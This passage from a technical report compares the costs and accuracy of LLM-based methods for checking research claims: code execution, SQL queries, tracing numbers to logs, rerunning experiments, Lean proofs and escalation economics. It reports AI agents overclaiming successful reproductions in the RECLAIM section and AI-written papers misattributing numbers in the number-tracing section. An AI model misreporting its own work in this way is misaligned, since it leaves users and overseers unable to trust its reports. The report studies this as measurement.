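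The table leaves out the cost of false alarms. o3 reported 4.8 problems per paper, and the two judges accepted about 1.4 of them. A person would have to read and dismiss the other 3.4, and a few minutes of a specialist's time costs far more than the 6 cents spent on the model. No expert checked which reports were real. Every paper in the test had a known error, so the results don't show how often these models would raise false alarms about a sound paper. The models had no tools and could check a calculation only by working through it in text.

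## Running code to check a claim

With code execution, an evaluator can compute an answer instead of reasoning its way to one. It can write a short program to check arithmetic, code or a table. It can also compare a paper's numbers with its experiment logs, or rerun the experiments. A short program costs at most a few cents per claim, while rerunning an experiment costs dollars and often fails before producing any evidence.

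The cost per settled claim is the total spent on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of claims that end with usable evidence. If each attempt costs c and a share p of attempts succeed, the cost per settled claim is c / p. For example, if a run costs $10 and succeeds one time in five, each settled claim costs $50.

### Judges that can run programs

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) gives LLM judges three tools for choosing the better of two replies: a code interpreter, a version of the interpreter with instructions for checking maths, and a fact checker that searches the web. A model first decides which tools, if any, would help with each reply. The system runs those tools on each reply separately, and in a final call a model then compares both replies, using the tools' findings, and picks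 the better one. If no tool looks useful, an ordinary judge decides.

The short prompt in the table asks the judge only to pick the better reply. The detailed prompt also tells the judge to write its own answer first.

| Pairs of replies | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5-Turbo, short prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
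| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, short prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

Tools improved accuracy most clearly on programming, but the baseline there was unusually weak. Each of the 310 pairs contained a correct solution and a GPT-4 solution that failed its tests, and every judge without tools did worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges favoured code that resembled their own. With tools, accuracy was a little over 20 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

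With tools, the older and weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did as well as GPT-4o. The interpreter writes tests, runs the code and produces a conclusion before the final call, so the judge has little left to work out. This hints that a small model may be enough once a program has done the checking.

On long factual answers, most of the gain came from the detailed prompt, which alone raised GPT-4o from 63% to 78%. Adding tools raised it another 2 points, which could be noise on 100 pairs.

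Tools helped on RewardMATH, a set of 483 maths problems, but helped little on 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. On those, the judges with tools reached only about 56%, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools beat them all. One of these problems asks how many years pass before a $90 lemon tree that brings in $7.50 a year starts to earn money. Both replies correctly divide 90 by 7.5, but one answers 12 and the other answers 13 because the tree only breaks even in year 12. Code can confirm the division but can't settle what the question means, which may explain why it helped so little on these problems.

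Tools also lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on easy programming items, where GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%. Switching on OpenAI's standard code and search tools, without the steps for choosing and using them, did not improve accuracy and produced many verdicts in an unusable format.

Findeis and colleagues give no dollar costs, but they note that the tool steps took most of the computation. Their design needs at least five model calls instead of one: two to choose tools, two to use them and one to decide. Running a small program costs almost nothing, but the fact checker is expensive. It splits each reply into single facts and allows three searches per fact, so two replies with ten facts each could take 60 searches. At one cent per search, that is 60 cents, the price of about 2,600 plain verdicts from Haiku 5.5.

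### Tables too large to read

Sometimes a program is the only practical way to check a claim. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) contains claims about 80 databases that average 4.6 million records each, far more than any model can read. One claim names the five Californian cities with the lowest school enrolment. The evaluator can send the database up to 20 SQL queries before answering that the data support the claim, contradict it or cannot settle it.

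The researchers ran 30 models on a balanced test set of about 1,000 claims. The last column shows how often a model identified claims that could be neither confirmed nor refuted from the data.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens used | Unanswerable claims recognised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.7% | 14 million | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 38 million | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 10 million | 67% |
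| GPT-5-nano | 78.7% | 24 million | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 14 million | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 10 million | 94% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.6% | 2 million | 98% |

Smaller models were not always cheaper to run. GPT-5-nano scored within 4 points of GPT-5-mini but used 70% more tokens, so it saves money only if its price per token is less than about 60% of GPT-5-mini's. Gemini 3 Flash used about a quarter as many tokens as Haiku 4.5, with nearly the same accuracy. The best models typically made four to eight queries per claim.

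The smallest open models were close to useless. Qwen3 1.7B labelled almost every claim as one that the data could not settle, and it recognised only 6% of the true claims. The stronger models instead gave firm verdicts too often. GPT-5-mini gave one on 22% of the claims that the data could not settle, and nearly three in ten of its "contradicted" verdicts were wrong.

All the commercial models tested were among their providers' cheaper ones, so the results don't show what a frontier model would add. GPT-5 wrote the claims from the results of expert-checked queries, and this may have favoured the smaller models in its family.

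The Haiku 4.5 run cost $43, or 4.3 cents per claim and 5.3 cents per correct verdict. Input to Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much. Allowing for its higher token count, the same work would cost about 0.6 cents per claim. The cost would be higher if a careless query returned hundreds of thousands of values, because that would trigger Haiku 5.5's higher rates for long prompts. Capping the number of rows a query can return would be a simple protection.

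### Tracing reported numbers to the logs

Readers can seldom check that the numbers in an ordinary paper came from the experiment it describes, because authors rarely publish their raw output. AI research agents leave a fuller record. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied the files of nine such agents and the papers they had written for a benchmark called Into the Unknown.

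Human annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers, and 211 of these were reported results. Of those, 158 had the right source in the files, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, model or statistic, and 6 were missing. One paper credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that is the baseline's in the files. Another reported an overhead factor of 1.57, which in the files is a running time in seconds.

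Searching the files for a number therefore proves little. That test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that uses no language model. It finds every entry that rounds to the reported number and then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the entry:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here C is the set of words around the number in the paper, E is the set of words that label the entry, and the bars denote the number of words in a set. The score is high when the two sets share many words and the label contains few irrelevant ones.

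The program then guards against coincidence by repeating the search with ten false values close to the real one, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. It certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and no false value scores as high. It certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits because a file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It did not certify a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, because the best match was a configuration setting.

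For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 judged each claim in one call, after seeing the passage and the three best-matching entries. The table covers 129 results that the researchers had not used for tuning. The files supported 94 of them and did not support the other 35.

| Method | Results accepted | Unsupported results accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number appears anywhere | 127 | 33 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
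| Strict program | 57 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 11 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Program and Opus 5.5 both accept | 52 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

Opus and the program had the same precision because Opus accepted more unsupported results but also accepted nearly all the supported ones. Across all 211 labelled results, Opus accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones and the program accepted 7. The two seldom made the same mistake, so requiring both to accept a result removed almost every error.

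The program is precise, but it certifies only about 23% of the results in a typical paper. In a separate sample, 19 of the 31 results it left uncertified were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more often than not. When Opus accepted numbers that the program had left uncertified, it was right on 40 of 50, which is accurate enough to decide what a person should look at first.

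Combining the two costs little, because only the numbers that the program certifies need a model call. The papers contained about 147 checkable numbers each. At the token counts in the first cost table, sending all of them to Fable 5.2 would cost $2.65 per paper. Sending only the certified quarter would cost about 60 cents, or roughly 2 cents for each number that both accept. Haiku 5.5 would cost an 80th as much, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not test any small models. Their program also failed to process 33 of the benchmark's 135 papers, mostly because the files were too large or took too long.

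### Rerunning a paper's own experiments

Logs can trace a reported number to its source, but checking whether the experiment produces it again requires a rerun. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reviews papers claim by claim. The system searches the literature, works through the derivations and compares the paper with its code. If a claim can be settled only by running code, the system plans an experiment, and an agent runs the paper's code in an isolated environment.

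When a run fails, the agent gets up to three rounds of repairs. It may fix software versions, file paths and launch commands, but it may not change the method. A result counts as evidence only if the dataset, metric and model match those in the claim.

Of the 300 papers in the test, 28 had code. The table follows them to the point where they yielded evidence.

| Stage | Papers that reached it | Papers lost on the way |
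|---|---:|---:|
| Code available | 28 | – |
| Data and software ready | 19 | 9 |
| At least one experiment finished | 14 | 5 |
| Reported metric recovered | 11 | 3 |
| Result matched the claim's conditions | 8 | 3 |

Nearly half of the 20 failures happened before any experiment started, because data or model files were missing or the software would not install. A cheap inspection of the repository could catch many of these cases before anyone pays for computing. The failures for the six papers at the bottom of the table cost more, because their experiments finished but produced no usable evidence about a claim.

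Repairs were worthwhile at first. Of the 56 experiments the system planned, 24 gave valid results without repair. The first round of repairs added 7 more, the second 4 and the third only 1.

In one case, a paper on generating 3D city scenes claimed that users could control the result with text. When the agent ran the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", the descriptions that reached the renderer were identical. The agent also measured image quality twice and got error scores of about 390 and 392, against 369 in the paper. A single model call that read the paper had marked the text-control claim as supported, while FactReview marked both the text-control and image-quality claims as questionable.

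Model calls cost $3.20 per paper on average. For the 14 papers where an experiment finished, the total was $14.40, of which $10.30 (71.5%) was for computing.

Counting failures roughly doubles the cost per paper. The 14 papers where at least one experiment finished cost $202 together. Another 14, where nothing finished, add $3.20 each in model calls, bringing the total to $246. That is $31 for each of the eight papers that yielded evidence, or about $7 for each of their 36 valid results. The true cost of useful evidence could be higher, because the estimate leaves out any computing on papers where no experiment finished and some valid results were probably too ambiguous to settle a claim. It could also be lower, because the model-call costs include checks that didn't require running code.

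When Yue and colleagues switched off execution for the 28 papers, the share of sound claims that the system marked as supported fell from 80.0% to 76.8%, and the share of problem claims that it wrongly marked as supported rose from 6.5% to 8.0%. With 680 sound claims and 510 problem claims, execution therefore improved only about 30 verdicts, at roughly $5 of computing each. The literature check was better value, at about 80 cents for each extra problem it helped find.

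The choice of model mattered much less than the procedure. On 60 papers, FactReview wrongly supported 7.2% of the problem claims with GPT-5.5 and 8.5% with Claude Opus 5.0, while a single call to the same models wrongly supported 30.2% and 26.8%. Yue and colleagues tested no small model. They did find that using an ordinary program to reach the verdict reduces false acceptances at no extra cost. In FactReview, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and the program then applies fixed rules to those judgments. When a language model applied the same rules to the same evidence, false acceptances rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

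The annotators started from claims that FactReview's own software had extracted, so the comparison with other systems may be biased in its favor. But the savings in human time look too large for any such bias to explain. Reviewers with a FactReview report needed 25 minutes per paper and found 9.4 known problems, compared with 96 minutes and 5.6 problems when they worked alone.

### The right number from the wrong method

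Rerunning the code can reproduce a paper's number even if the paper misdescribes how the authors obtained it. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in the output of AutoSOTA, an automated research system that publishes its reports with the code. Their tool, ReAgent, compares the report with the code and then runs the experiments.

Of 188 repositories, 92 lacked something essential, usually a dataset or a trained model, which left 96 to audit. ReAgent and Codex both used GPT-5.4, so the differences come from the procedure:

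| Measure | Codex | ReAgent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experiments ran to completion | 60.4% | 76.0% |
| Right about whether a rerun supports the result | 79.2% | 90.6% |
| Right about whether the code matches the report | 41.7% | 78.1% |
| Right about both | 35.4% | 70.8% |

ReAgent's 90.6% accuracy on reruns is a solid result. Only 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported numbers, so a tool that rejected all 96 would have scored about 66%. Its 78.1% accuracy at comparing code with text is less impressive, because 68 of the repositories had no mismatch and a tool that passed all 96 would have scored 71%. Codex scored far below 71% because it raised so many false alarms. Its scores imply that it flagged about 47 of the 68 repositories with no mismatch, compared with about 16 for ReAgent.

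Of the 33 repositories that reproduced their numbers, eight had code that did not match the report. An evaluator that only reran the code would have passed all eight, while ReAgent's comparison of text and code caught seven. Reading the code is also much cheaper than running it.

Shen and colleagues count a blocked run as a failure to support the claim. This makes sense for their score, but a blocked run doesn't show that the research is wrong. In one repository, the file that should have held the trained model was a saved web page. ReAgent could run only part of the experiment and got an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24, but it correctly labelled the run as blocked. An evaluator that compared only the two scores would have concluded that the reported one was exaggerated. Shen and colleagues give no cost figures.

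### When the agent has to rebuild the experiment

Reruns get harder when authors release less. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper, the researchers fixed in advance one central result, how closely a rerun had to match it, and the number of hours allowed on an H100 graphics processor.

The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 results (41%) when the authors had released code, data and the trained model. It reproduced 9 of 33 (27%) when it had to train the model itself, and 4 of 33 (12%) when it also had to write the code. Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded.

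The 396 runs that started cost $4,835, excluding the grading model's fees. GPUs, at $2 an hour, accounted for 78% of that total. The average cost was $12.21 per run and $66 per confirmed reproduction.

A stronger agent reproduced more results, but each success cost nearly as much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 results, compared with 10 for MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest agent, and used about two and a half times as much processor time. Processor time cost about $50 per success for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and $53 for MiniMax-M2.7. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so current agents may be able to achieve higher success rates.

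Bigger budgets would probably not have helped, because the failed attempts used only 29% of theirs on average. In 63 runs, the agent wrote its own implementation of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. The most demanding papers were the worst value, as the 48 attempts with a 96-hour budget used about $570 of processor time in total and produced one reproduction.

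A failed reproduction is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but did not reproduce the target result. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand, so the cause could be the paper, the agent, the hardware or chance. Even if all 76 runs counted as settling a claim, each settled claim would cost $32.

The agents' own reports of success were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader, Claude Sonnet 5, confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, of which the grader confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when the grader found 27. Users therefore have to pay for a second model to read the logs. Sonnet 5 had an F1 of 0.82 when compared with human graders, so some of the 73 may also be wrong.

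### What a settled claim costs

The table compares the costs of these checks on one scale. The figures for *CLAIMDB* and RECLAIM come from recorded spending. The figure for tracing numbers is calculated from the token counts in the first cost table and the price of Fable 5.2, and the figure for FactReview is the estimate above.

| Check | Cost per attempt | Share settled | Cost per settled claim |
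|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tracing a number, program and model | $0.004 | 21% | $0.02 |
| Querying a database, Haiku 4.5 | $0.04 | 81% | $0.05 |
| Running released code, FactReview | $4.40 | 64% | $7 |
| Reproducing a central result, RECLAIM | $12.21 | 18% | $66 |

"Settled" means something different in each row: a number that both checkers accept, a correct verdict, a valid experimental result, or a confirmed reproduction. But these definitions alone can't explain the differences in cost. One reproduction costs as much as about 1,200 correct database verdicts or 3,300 traced numbers.

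A cheaper model lowers the cost of a query or a traced number almost in proportion to its price. It saves little on a rerun, where computing makes up more than 70% of the cost. Even with free tokens, the RECLAIM figure would have fallen only from $66 to about $52.

### Proofs checked by machine

To check a mathematical claim, an evaluator can run a proof checker. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) is a set of AI agents that translate the proofs in a statistics paper into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents follow the paper's own argument instead of looking for a new one, so a step that fails points to a problem in the paper.

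In a demonstration, the agents checked a short note claiming that x² ≥ x for every real number. They could not justify one step of its proof, and they then proved in Lean that the claim is false, with x = 1/2 as the counterexample. In a harder test, the system checked the versions of three published papers from before their public corrections. In all three, it found the known error at the step identified in the correction.

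Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but the translated statement may differ from the original. A separate agent therefore compares the two before anyone tries to prove the result, and the final report includes the translation so that a person can check it too. Results that rest on a cited theorem get only a conditional verdict, which names the theorem.

The work takes hours per paper, and KAPPA splits it between two models. The cheaper one, Claude Sonnet, drafts the statements and proofs, and the more expensive Claude Opus reviews them and takes over when a proof gets stuck. This split and shorter instructions for each agent cut the cost of a run by about three quarters without changing a verdict. Sonnet can safely write the proofs because Lean rejects every invalid one. No such check exists for whether a translation is faithful, so She and Wang use Opus for that.

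## Choosing an evaluator for research claims

No published experiment seems to combine all five add-ons with small, reasoning and frontier models on research claims, but two papers cover part of that combination. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) plots 16 set-ups on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, by cost per claim and a faithfulness score. Only the plain prompt and a method called EGSR, at about 5 cents per claim, were on the Pareto frontier. Debates between models cost more and scored lower. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) compares step-by-step prompting, reflection, repeated sampling and debate. In three of its comparisons, reflection changed accuracy by +2.0, −2.0 and +0.5 points, and more than doubled the tokens used per correct answer each time.

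A user therefore has to combine separate studies with a test on their own claims. They also need a rule for how much to pay for accuracy.

### The price of an error

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, start from the price of error, the most a user would pay to avoid one wrong answer. The best model is the one with the lowest total:

Total cost per claim = cost of the verdict + price of error × error rate

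They also put a price on waiting and on cases where the model declines to answer. Waiting costs almost nothing for a batch that runs overnight. Each "not enough information" verdict costs as much as having a person check the claim.

Suppose three evaluators have these invented costs and accuracies. The last three columns give the total cost of evaluating 1,000 claims, each assuming a different cost per error.

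| Evaluator | Cost per claim | Accuracy | Error costs $0.10 | Error costs $10 | Error costs $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheap | $0.002 | 80% | **$22** | $2,002 | $40,002 |
| Middle | $0.02 | 88% | $32 | **$1,220** | $24,020 |
| Expensive | $3 | 92% | $3,008 | $3,800 | **$19,000** |

The middle evaluator is worth its extra cost over the cheap one when an error costs more than about $0.23. This is the cost of each additional correct verdict, found by dividing the extra $0.018 per claim by the 8-point gain in accuracy. By the same calculation, the expensive evaluator is worth its extra cost over the middle one when an error costs more than about $75.

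The estimated price of an error is the cost of the harm multiplied by the chance that an error causes it. For a wrong medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson put the cost of a malpractice suit at $500,000 and the chance that an error leads to one at about 1 in 1,500, which gives $333. This figure leaves out the harm to the patient, so it far understates the real cost of the error. For a research claim, if one wrong acceptance in 20 leads to ten hours of wasted work at $60 an hour, the price is $30 and the middle evaluator is the best choice.

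Zellinger and Thomson applied the method to difficult maths questions, on which reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as other models. They report that reasoning models are worth the extra cost once an error costs more than $0.01, according to their abstract, or $0.20, according to their results section. Both figures are below the cost of one minute of a specialist's time. They conclude that users should typically buy the most powerful model. That advice assumes the powerful model is more accurate on the user's task. It usually is on maths, but price did not predict accuracy among the eight citation judges that Leung and colleagues tested.

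### Separate prices for the two kinds of error

A false acceptance often does more harm than a false rejection, so the formula can price them separately:

Total cost per claim = cost of the verdict + w × a × A + (1 − w) × r × R

Here w is the share of claims that are wrong, a is the false acceptance rate, r is the false rejection rate, and A and R are the losses from each false acceptance and each false rejection.

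*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) provides real numbers to put into it. The paper compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort with Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability without writing text. Both judged the same 495 claims against supplied evidence. The researchers work for a company that sells claim checking. The false rejections below are calculated from their published counts.

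| Measure | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 46 of 198 (23%) | 28 of 198 (14%) |
| Supported claims rejected | 54 of 297 (18%) | 79 of 297 (27%) |
| Cost of 1,000 verdicts | $0.05 | $8.93 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in the two error rates are too large to be. Per 1,000 claims, Astra prevents about 36 false acceptances, adds about 51 false rejections and costs $9 more. If clearing a false rejection costs $2 in staff time, Astra is the better choice when a false acceptance costs more than about $3.

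The choice of evaluator depends heavily on the share of claims that are unsupported, which was 40% in this test. If it were 5% and the error rates stayed the same, Astra would prevent about 5 false acceptances per 1,000 claims but add 80 false rejections. Using Astra would then be justified only if a false acceptance cost more than about $37.

### When wrong claims are rare

Rarity also makes flags less trustworthy. Suppose that an evaluator catches 90% of wrong claims and flags 10% of right ones. For 1,000 claims, the results are:

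| Wrong claims in the batch | Wrong claims flagged | Right claims flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 120 (12%) | 108 | 88 | 55% |
| 250 (25%) | 225 | 75 | 75% |

When errors are rare, reducing false rejections does more to make flags useful than catching more errors. If 5% of claims are wrong, two thirds of the flags are false alarms. Catching every wrong claim would raise the share of correct flags only from 32% to 34%, while cutting false rejections from 10% to 2% would raise it to 70%.

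The second and third rows are close to real rates. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations misrepresented their source and 11.9% did so seriously. A user who cares only about serious errors therefore faces a lower base rate, and more false alarms, than one who wants to catch every error.

An evaluator's flags can be reliable where errors are common. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that found an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2025. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 flags they reviewed, or 83%. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues recommend checking references with a language model mainly where bad references are common or a person reviews the flags.

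Pooling several evaluators can catch more errors but also produces more false alarms. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms. If three evaluators each independently flag 10% of correct claims, a pool that accepts a flag from any of them would flag about 27%.

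The share of flagged claims is also a poor estimate of the share that are wrong. In the first row of the table, the evaluator flags 14% of claims when only 5% are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct such figures with error rates measured on a human-labelled sample. For flags, the standard correction is:

share wrong = (share flagged − false rejection rate) / (catch rate − false rejection rate)

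This gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The correction becomes unstable when the evaluator flags right and wrong claims at similar rates, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against assuming that an evaluator has the same error rates on different models' output.

### How many test claims a comparison needs

When two evaluators judge the same claims, only the claims on which exactly one of them is right show which is better. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the calculation for such paired tests. For small gains, it comes close to:

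claims needed = 7.85 × d / g²

Here d is the share of claims on which the evaluators disagree and g is the gain in accuracy. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Gain to detect | Disagree on 10% | Disagree on 15% | Disagree on 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 790 |
| 8 points | 120 | 180 | 310 |

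If two evaluators disagree on 15% of 1,300 claims, they differ on 195. A 3-point gain in accuracy means one is right on 117 of those and the other on 78.

The same formula can be solved for the smallest gain that a test would usually detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) does this for video questions. Jev and Astra disagreed on 15.2% of 495 claims, so that test could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more, and the measured gap was 1.4 points. Finding "no significant difference" on 100 or 200 claims is very weak evidence against a small gain.

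Kotawala found that users of common sample-size calculators can easily get half the number of test items they need. Comparing accuracies of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between the models' results, requires 1,028 items. Three of the five tools and formulas examined return a figure for one group in an unpaired test, and a user who reduces that figure by 30% to allow for the correlation gets 515.

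Claims from the same paper also provide less information than the same number of unrelated claims. Kotawala compared neighbouring pairs in the top ten on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. The test could not separate four of the nine pairs, and this rose to six when Kotawala allowed for clustering by subject.

A random sample may contain too few wrong claims to measure false acceptances. At a 5% error rate, 1,300 claims include about 65 wrong ones, and a measured catch rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. It is more efficient to include extra wrong claims in the test and then recalculate the expected costs for the real mix of right and wrong claims.

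Testing for a 3-point gain is not worthwhile for a single batch of 1,000 claims. The test would require labelling 1,300 claims, which takes 108 hours at five minutes each, and the gain would fix about 30 verdicts. A test of around 200 claims can detect an 8-point gain. If it doesn't show a gain that large, the user can reasonably choose the cheaper evaluator.

### A framework for assessing automated graders

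Accuracy figures show how often an evaluator disagrees with people, but they don't show whether the disagreement follows a pattern. The UK AI Security Institute has developed a statistical framework for finding out. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, predict each score from the identity of the grader and the features of the item. For an evaluator that passes or flags claims, a simple version would be:

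log-odds of passing = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × claim type + β₃ × (grader × claim type)

The grader variable is +1 for the language model and −1 for a person. A positive β₁ means the model is more lenient overall. The last term shows whether it is especially lenient on one type of claim, such as claims about causes. Adding the length of the claim's explanation would show whether the model is more lenient when explanations are long.

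The method is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. A user can decide in advance which differences between graders are too small to matter, and treat the graders as equivalent if the whole range for their difference falls within that limit. This is stronger evidence of equivalence than failing to find a significant difference.

Dubois and colleagues give a series of examples in which a researcher compares her own scores with an automated grader's, and then adds more graders, models and questions. In one example, most of the disagreement comes from the automated graders consistently giving lower scores. A standard measure of agreement is below zero, which suggests that the graders hardly agree, but agreement is much higher once the researcher subtracts each grader's average shift. A user can correct a consistent shift by changing the prompt or the pass mark, but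 reducing random disagreement requires repeated sampling or a better model.

The examples in the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* all use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how real graders behave. The framework also needs a sample graded by both people and the model, and it can't reveal errors that people and the model share. The institute provides the code in an open-source package.

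### When escalation pays

When a cheap evaluator passes its doubtful claims to an expensive one, the average cost is:

Cost per claim = cheap cost + share escalated × expensive cost

Escalation costs less than using the expensive evaluator for everything if the share escalated is below 1 − (cheap cost / expensive cost). That condition is easy to meet. To be worth adding to the cheap evaluator, escalation must also satisfy:

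accuracy gain on the escalated claims × price of error > expensive cost

Suppose the middle evaluator from the first table ($0.02, 88%) sends 15% of claims to the expensive one ($3, 92%), and that on those claims the middle evaluator would be right 60% of the time and the expensive one 80%. The cost is then $0.47 per claim, and accuracy rises to 91%. Sending those claims on is worth the money once an error costs more than $15. Using the expensive evaluator for every claim is better only if an error costs more than about $250.

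If the system picked claims at random, the expensive evaluator would gain only its usual 4 points on them. The threshold would then be $75, about the same as for using it on every claim. Escalation therefore depends on finding the claims where the expensive evaluator is most likely to do better. Zellinger and Thomson express this as:

error rate = (1 − s) × e₁ + s × e₂ + cov(D, errors of 2) − cov(D, errors of 1)

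Here s is the share of claims escalated, e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates, and D is 1 for an escalated claim and 0 otherwise. The covariances measure how closely escalation coincides with each model's errors. With random escalation both are zero, and the result is a weighted average of the two models' error rates.

In the maths tests, using a large Qwen3 model for everything usually beat escalation once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was escalation from Llama 3.1 405B, which was worthwhile at error costs of up to $10,000. That model was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but better at recognising its own errors. However, Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which may have made it look better at recognising its errors than it was.

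Do Rosario and Atef simulated escalation from Jev to Astra, based on Jev's stated probability. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets.

| Set-up | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost of 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Escalating 30% of claims | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Escalating exactly Jev's errors | 82.9% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

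Escalation cut the cost by two thirds compared with Astra alone, but escalating a similar share of claims at random did about as well, for $2.81. Jev was more confident in a right verdict than in a wrong one 72% of the time, which makes its confidence a better signal than the score spread that failed in Lail and Markham's test. But with 495 claims, the researchers could not show that selecting claims by confidence beat selecting them at random. Escalation cost 61 times as much as Jev alone for a measured gain of 0.8 points, and the true gain might be zero. The last row can't be achieved in practice because it requires knowing the right answers, but it shows how much a better signal could add. RACER, the trained router that reads the texts, is one attempt to build such a signal.

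Users also need to choose the escalation threshold on one set of claims and measure the result on another. When Do Rosario and Atef used the same claims for both, accuracy looked 1.7 points higher and the cost fell to $1.62.

### Why old results need rerunning

A published accuracy figure depends on how many tokens the researchers let the model use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this on five benchmarks by giving six frontier models far more tokens than usual and letting them submit answers repeatedly.

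| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

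Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, partly because they solved harder tasks. A comparison at one small budget can therefore understate progress between models. The reported gains are probably larger than a user would see, because the researchers counted the best answer from each run, even when the model had no way to tell which answer was best.

These were tests of solving problems, so the effect sizes won't carry over to judging claims. Still, an old comparison at a single token limit may rank current models wrongly, and extra tokens may help a lot with one kind of claim and not at all with another. A rerun of the comparison should cover at least two effort settings.

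The software around the model also affects cost. Hugging Face reports a test in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the agent configuration. Unreliable behaviour can go unnoticed in a single run. On one agent benchmark, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating every run eight times would have raised the cost of one public leaderboard from $40,000 to $320,000, so few published results include such checks. Running the labelled sample three times is affordable for an evaluator that costs a fraction of a cent per verdict.

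Old prices distort the decision even if the accuracies still hold. Zellinger and Thomson's results use prices from June 2025, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Haiku 5.5 now costs a twentieth of that for input and a sixteenth for output. If the cost gap between two options shrinks tenfold, the price of error at which the upgrade is worth buying also falls tenfold.

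### A procedure for 1,000 research claims

1. **Set the prices and estimate the error rate.** Decide what a false acceptance and a false rejection would cost. Then check 100 random claims by hand. If five are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 11%, which is precise enough to show whether most flags will be false alarms.

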